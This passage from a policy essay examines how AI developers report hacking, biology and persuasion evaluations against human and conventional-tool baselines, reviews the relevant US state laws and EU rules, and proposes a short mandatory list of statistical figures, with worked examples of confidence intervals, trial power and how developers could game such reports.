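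The paper describes extending STREAM to hacking as "relatively straightforward", but nobody appears to have published a version for it.

### How model reports measured up

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard, which they had all helped to write. The reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the most detailed of their time and came out before STREAM.

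Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met in part or in full by at least one report, and eight of those were met in full. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question and stating what results would have changed the company's conclusion. Individual reports met far fewer. For any one test, Anthropic's report met at most 11 of 23 criteria in part or in full, and Google's met at most 5 of 19. OpenAI's met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

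Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it was better than its predecessors but not how it compared with people. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts and found that the model did better on three of six tests, while scores on the other three were too close to tell which was ahead. They acknowledged that one comparison was uneven, because the virology test required experts to identify every correct statement but the model only had to pick a single answer.

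The same difference in format affected whether OpenAI's results showed progress. On the easier version of the virology test, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. On the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Developers who report a baseline score therefore also have to specify which version of the test produced it.

These reports are now old, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. But the weakness extends well beyond biology. *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist for designing, running and reporting human baselines, and applies it to 115 baselines from across AI research. It concludes that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI reliably.

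### What the law requires

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), such a company must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a new model. The reporting duties don't mention uplift studies, sample sizes or error rates, so a company might comply by writing only that it ran a trial and found no significant uplift. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that "mere transparency is insufficient", but the law doesn't guarantee transparency about baselines.

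New York's RAISE Act, as amended, imposes the same duty in nearly the same words (New York State Senate, 2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers must register by that date and that the state announced a special enforcement unit in November.

Both laws include a non-AI baseline in their definition of catastrophic risk. The definition excludes risks from information the public can already get in much the same form elsewhere, unless the only other source is a foundation model (a large general-purpose model like those behind chatbots). A developer therefore can't use this exclusion by pointing to a competitor's chatbot, which makes the baseline stricter in that respect than several in the companies' own safety frameworks.

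However, the exclusion compares information, while uplift depends on what people can do with it. Even if every fact a novice needs is online, the novice might still fail without a chatbot to pick out the relevant facts and correct mistakes. It is also unclear how the exclusion applies to a web page that a chatbot wrote.

The definition covers only some of the claims developers make. Hacking counts if the model attacks "with no meaningful human oversight", which seems to leave out a model that helps a beginner carry out an attack. The definition doesn't include political persuasion.

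Illinois passed the third state law, which is the first to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit requirement starts in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers must also publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which the other two states don't require, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. That format would suit a standard list of figures.

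Under the EU AI Act, developers send their disclosures to regulators instead of publishing them (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). A voluntary Code of Practice supplies the details. METR's (2025) sample safety framework, which cites the Code, has sections on rigorous evaluations and on the contents of model reports. But if only regulators read those reports, outsiders may never learn which baseline a company used.

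Government AI institutes have also published non-binding advice. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department (ISED) sets out principles on behalf of an international network of these institutes, and describes them as consistent with guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. ISED recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, its 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. ISED also asks evaluators to declare conflicts of interest, which would help readers of software security studies because many of those come from companies testing their own products. It doesn't ask for a comparison with people or conventional tools.

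### A short mandatory list

A mandatory list has to be short enough for a busy company to complete and an auditor to check. Each figure on this list has changed a conclusion or could have.

| Type of claim | Figures to report |
|---|---|
| Every claim | What the baseline was, its budget of time and money, its score, the number of people or runs, and the margin of error |
| Hacking | Precision, with the number of findings checked and who checked them; full cost per confirmed finding; false positive rate only if sound items can be counted |
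| Biology | Success rate in both arms; the smallest effect the study could reliably detect |
| Persuasion | Effect against an active control and against a named human or campaign baseline; how much of it lasts; cost, including the cost of reaching people |

Which baseline is used can reverse the conclusion of an evaluation. A coding agent that finds 26 of 40 flaws seems less dangerous if a plain fuzzer found 30. The baseline's time budget can also change the outcome. In one comparison, one fuzzer led another after six hours but trailed it after 24.

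For hacking, a precision figure means little without the number of findings it is based on. If a developer checks ten findings and nine are real, the true precision could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. If it checks 1,000 and 900 are real, the range is 88% to 92%.

The developer should also check a random sample of findings, or explain how it chose which ones to check. Outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the Anthropic findings they checked, but those findings were not a random sample. Reviewing a random 200 of the 31,590 remaining candidates would be enough to estimate their precision to within about seven percentage points. At the $200 per review assumed earlier, that would cost $40,000, compared with $6.3 million to review them all.

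Developers should publish the totals used to calculate the cost per confirmed finding, including the cost of failed runs and triage. Readers could then recalculate the figure for serious flaws alone or without duplicates. Developers should leave the false positive rate blank for searches of real software, because nobody can count the items that have no flaws.

A biology trial should report the success rates in both arms, because a ratio of 2.5 could mean a rise from 2% to 5% or from 25% to 63%. It should also report the smallest detectable effect, usually the gain that the trial had an 80% chance of detecting, so that readers can interpret a null result. Active Site's main finding would then read "5.2% with AI, 6.6% without, smallest detectable gain about 15 percentage points", which readers would be unlikely to mistake for evidence that AI doesn't help.

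Before a trial, researchers should calculate the smallest gain it could reliably detect, using the success rate they expect in the control arm. Afterwards, they should recalculate it using the actual rate. Active Site's planners expected 18.8%, and at that rate a trial of that size could reliably detect a gain of about 20 points, roughly a doubling. At the actual rate of 6.6%, it could detect a gain of about 15 points, which is smaller in points but would have required AI to more than triple the success rate.

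Anthropic published the scores from its Opus 4 planning trial but not the smallest gain the trial could detect. If the unexplained "± 13%" describes how much individual scores varied, and they varied equally in every group, then the trial, with nine people per group, could reliably detect a gain of about 18 percentage points. Under the same assumptions, it would have missed a model's raising the average from 25% to 35% about two times in three.

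For persuasion, developers should report which people the AI was compared with, as well as results against an active control, since AI's lead over random laypeople was twice its lead over coached debaters. They should also report how long the effect lasts, because one effect of 12.9 points shrank to 1.9 within a year. If they estimate cost, they should publish their prices and the share of the effect they assume will survive outside the survey. The estimate that AI persuades voters more cheaply than advertising assumed that all of AI's effect would survive, but only 1% of advertising's. Readers could discover this only because the researchers stated both assumptions.

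### How the list could become binding

Regulators may not need new legislation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that New York's financial regulator has broad authority to write rules under the RAISE Act, and the regulator might be able to use it to specify what a summary of results must contain. Large developers could also bind themselves by writing the list into the frameworks they publish, since California and New York legally require them to comply with those frameworks.

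Developers could use the same form in every jurisdiction. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the think tank IAPS, takes this approach to models that companies use internally. It offers a single standard for reporting their risks, designed to satisfy three sets of rules.

The list names quantities and leaves the choice of test to the evaluator, which mostly answers the common objection that detailed rules go out of date. A new hacking test would still have a baseline, a budget and a sample size. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports mandatory transparency as a starting point for a technology that "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track", and that pace is a good reason not to write particular tests into law. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) cites a warning from Stanford that models now master within months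 tests that were meant to stay difficult for years.

### Can trials keep up with releases?

Companies usually release a model a few days to a few weeks after finishing it, according to METR. The Active Site trial ran for eight weeks, and four new leading models came out in that time. Setting up and running the trial took four people more than a year.

Most of the list doesn't require a trial, though. A company that has searched software for flaws already knows how many findings it checked and what the search cost. Gemini's missing expert scores were available in published papers. The timing problem affects the biology trials and measurements of how long persuasion lasts, so the law could set a later deadline for those. Results from a follow-up survey five months after a conversation can't appear in a report due on release day, but the company could promise a date for them.

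For biology, METR proposes additional trials about twice a year, each covering several models, and benchmarks to test individual releases in between. If each trial cost $1.9 million, as Active Site's did, two a year would cost $3.8 million. Five companies sharing that equally would each pay $760,000, or about 0.15% of the revenue at which the state laws begin to apply.

Good benchmarks also cost similar amounts. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench, a broader set of biology questions, cost $2.9 million. Developers can rerun a benchmark on every new model, but models now outscore experts on most benchmarks within months, after which developers can no longer use those benchmarks to show that a model is safe. METR considers the shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

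A more sensitive trial would cost more. Active Site spent about $12,400 per participant. Detecting a doubling of its 6.6% success rate would take more than 600 participants, or about $7.5 million at the same cost per person. The actual total would probably be lower because most of the costs are fixed.

Twice-yearly trials would still leave long gaps. If four leading models appeared every eight weeks, about 13 would come out between the start of one trial and the start of the next. METR accepts this risk where a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release and misuse in the meantime is unlikely, but not for releases that nobody can reverse. A company should therefore wait for a trial before publishing a model's weights if other tests suggest that the model might be dangerous.

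A shared trial also shows little about each company's model if participants can switch freely between models, because it measures what the whole group adds. Giving each model a separate arm would solve this, but each arm would need its own participants. As a reasonable compromise, developers could cite the latest shared trial, name the models it used, and report how much better the new model does than those models on the same benchmarks.

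### Details that could help attackers

Almost nothing on the list would help anyone carry out an attack. Nobody could learn to grow a virus from knowing that 77 people used AI, that 5.2% of them succeeded or that the control arm had eight weeks. The sensitive details are the pathogen involved, the flaws that developers haven't yet fixed, and the methods for getting round a model's safeguards. A low cost per working attack might attract some criminals, but the UK's AI Security Institute already publishes such costs for its simulated networks.

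STREAM lets developers leave dangerous details out of the public report if they share them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement. ISED recommends three separate levels of disclosure for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer whose model is being tested. California and New York allow redactions for public safety and trade secrets, but the company generally has to describe and justify each redaction and keep the unredacted version for five years.

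Some channels for confidential sharing exist or have been proposed. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. SecureBio tests models for biological risks before release and has published reports separately from the developers.

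Developers should publish the basic figures even if they also allow confidential review, because more readers will find more mistakes. Anthropic published the control group's score of 25%, and without that figure Ho and Berg couldn't have pointed out that no model could reach Anthropic's upper warning level. A single reviewer with access to everything might have missed this problem.

### How a developer could game the list

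Developers have reasons both to overstate and to understate how much their models improve on non-AI baselines. A weak baseline, such as a fuzzer with a poor harness, helps a company sell its security scanner, while a company that wants to avoid expensive safeguards benefits from a strong control group, a small trial or a half-hearted effort to get the best from its model.

A developer can easily manipulate any single figure. Suppose a search costs $20,000 and produces 100 reports, 40 of which are real, and each report costs $200 to review. The developer could review and publish only the ten reports that the model is most confident about, nine of which are real.

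| | All 100 reports | Ten most confident |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 40% | 90% |
| Real flaws reported | 40 | 9 |
| Cost per confirmed finding | $1,000 | About $2,400 |

Publishing only the ten highest-confidence reports more than doubles the precision, but it also more than doubles the cost per confirmed finding, so a developer gains less from this selection if it has to report both figures. Recall would also fall, so developers should have to report it whenever a test contains a known set of flaws. A developer could still lower its cost per finding by counting trivial bugs, but that would be harder if it had to report the count by severity, as judged by the software's maintainers.

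A developer that reports paired figures can still choose a convenient baseline after seeing the results. The best protection is for the developer to set the baseline, the main measure and the smallest effect that would cause concern in advance, and to file them with a regulator or independent evaluator. STREAM's criteria include whether developers did something similar for their overall conclusions. An auditor could compare the filed plan with the published report in an afternoon, whereas judging whether a fuzzer was tested fairly requires an expert.

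### When a baseline can be left out

A developer doesn't need an expensive human trial if its model plainly fails at something an attacker would need it to do, but showing this takes many attempts. A model that fails all of 20 attempts could still have a success rate of almost 14%, and ruling out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 failures in a row. Even a low rate can be enough for an attacker who can check results automatically, because at 5% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is 64%.

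The developer also has to show that the model failed for lack of ability. A refusal doesn't count, since someone may find a way round it, and nor does a failure caused by missing tools. The test should be easy, because a model can fail a difficult test and still be useful to a novice. A model that can't complete a whole attack alone may also help a person with parts of it. Failing at the whole attack is enough to show that the model can't replace a human attacker, but to rule out uplift, the developer has to show that it fails at the separate steps too.

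STREAM accepts two other reasons for having no human score. One is that a human test isn't feasible, for example because export controls restrict who may see the questions. The developer must then offer another comparison, such as thresholds set by a panel of experts. A smaller company can show that its model scores below a stronger one. That is good evidence if the stronger model has been through a proper trial, but STREAM warns that comparing models only with each other can hide a dangerous absolute level of ability.

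The other reason is that a human score wouldn't be informative, for instance when earlier models have already far outscored experts. This justifies leaving experts out of a benchmark, but not leaving the internet-only arm out of a trial with novices, because a model can beat every expert on a written test and still be little help to someone who has to use its answers in a laboratory.
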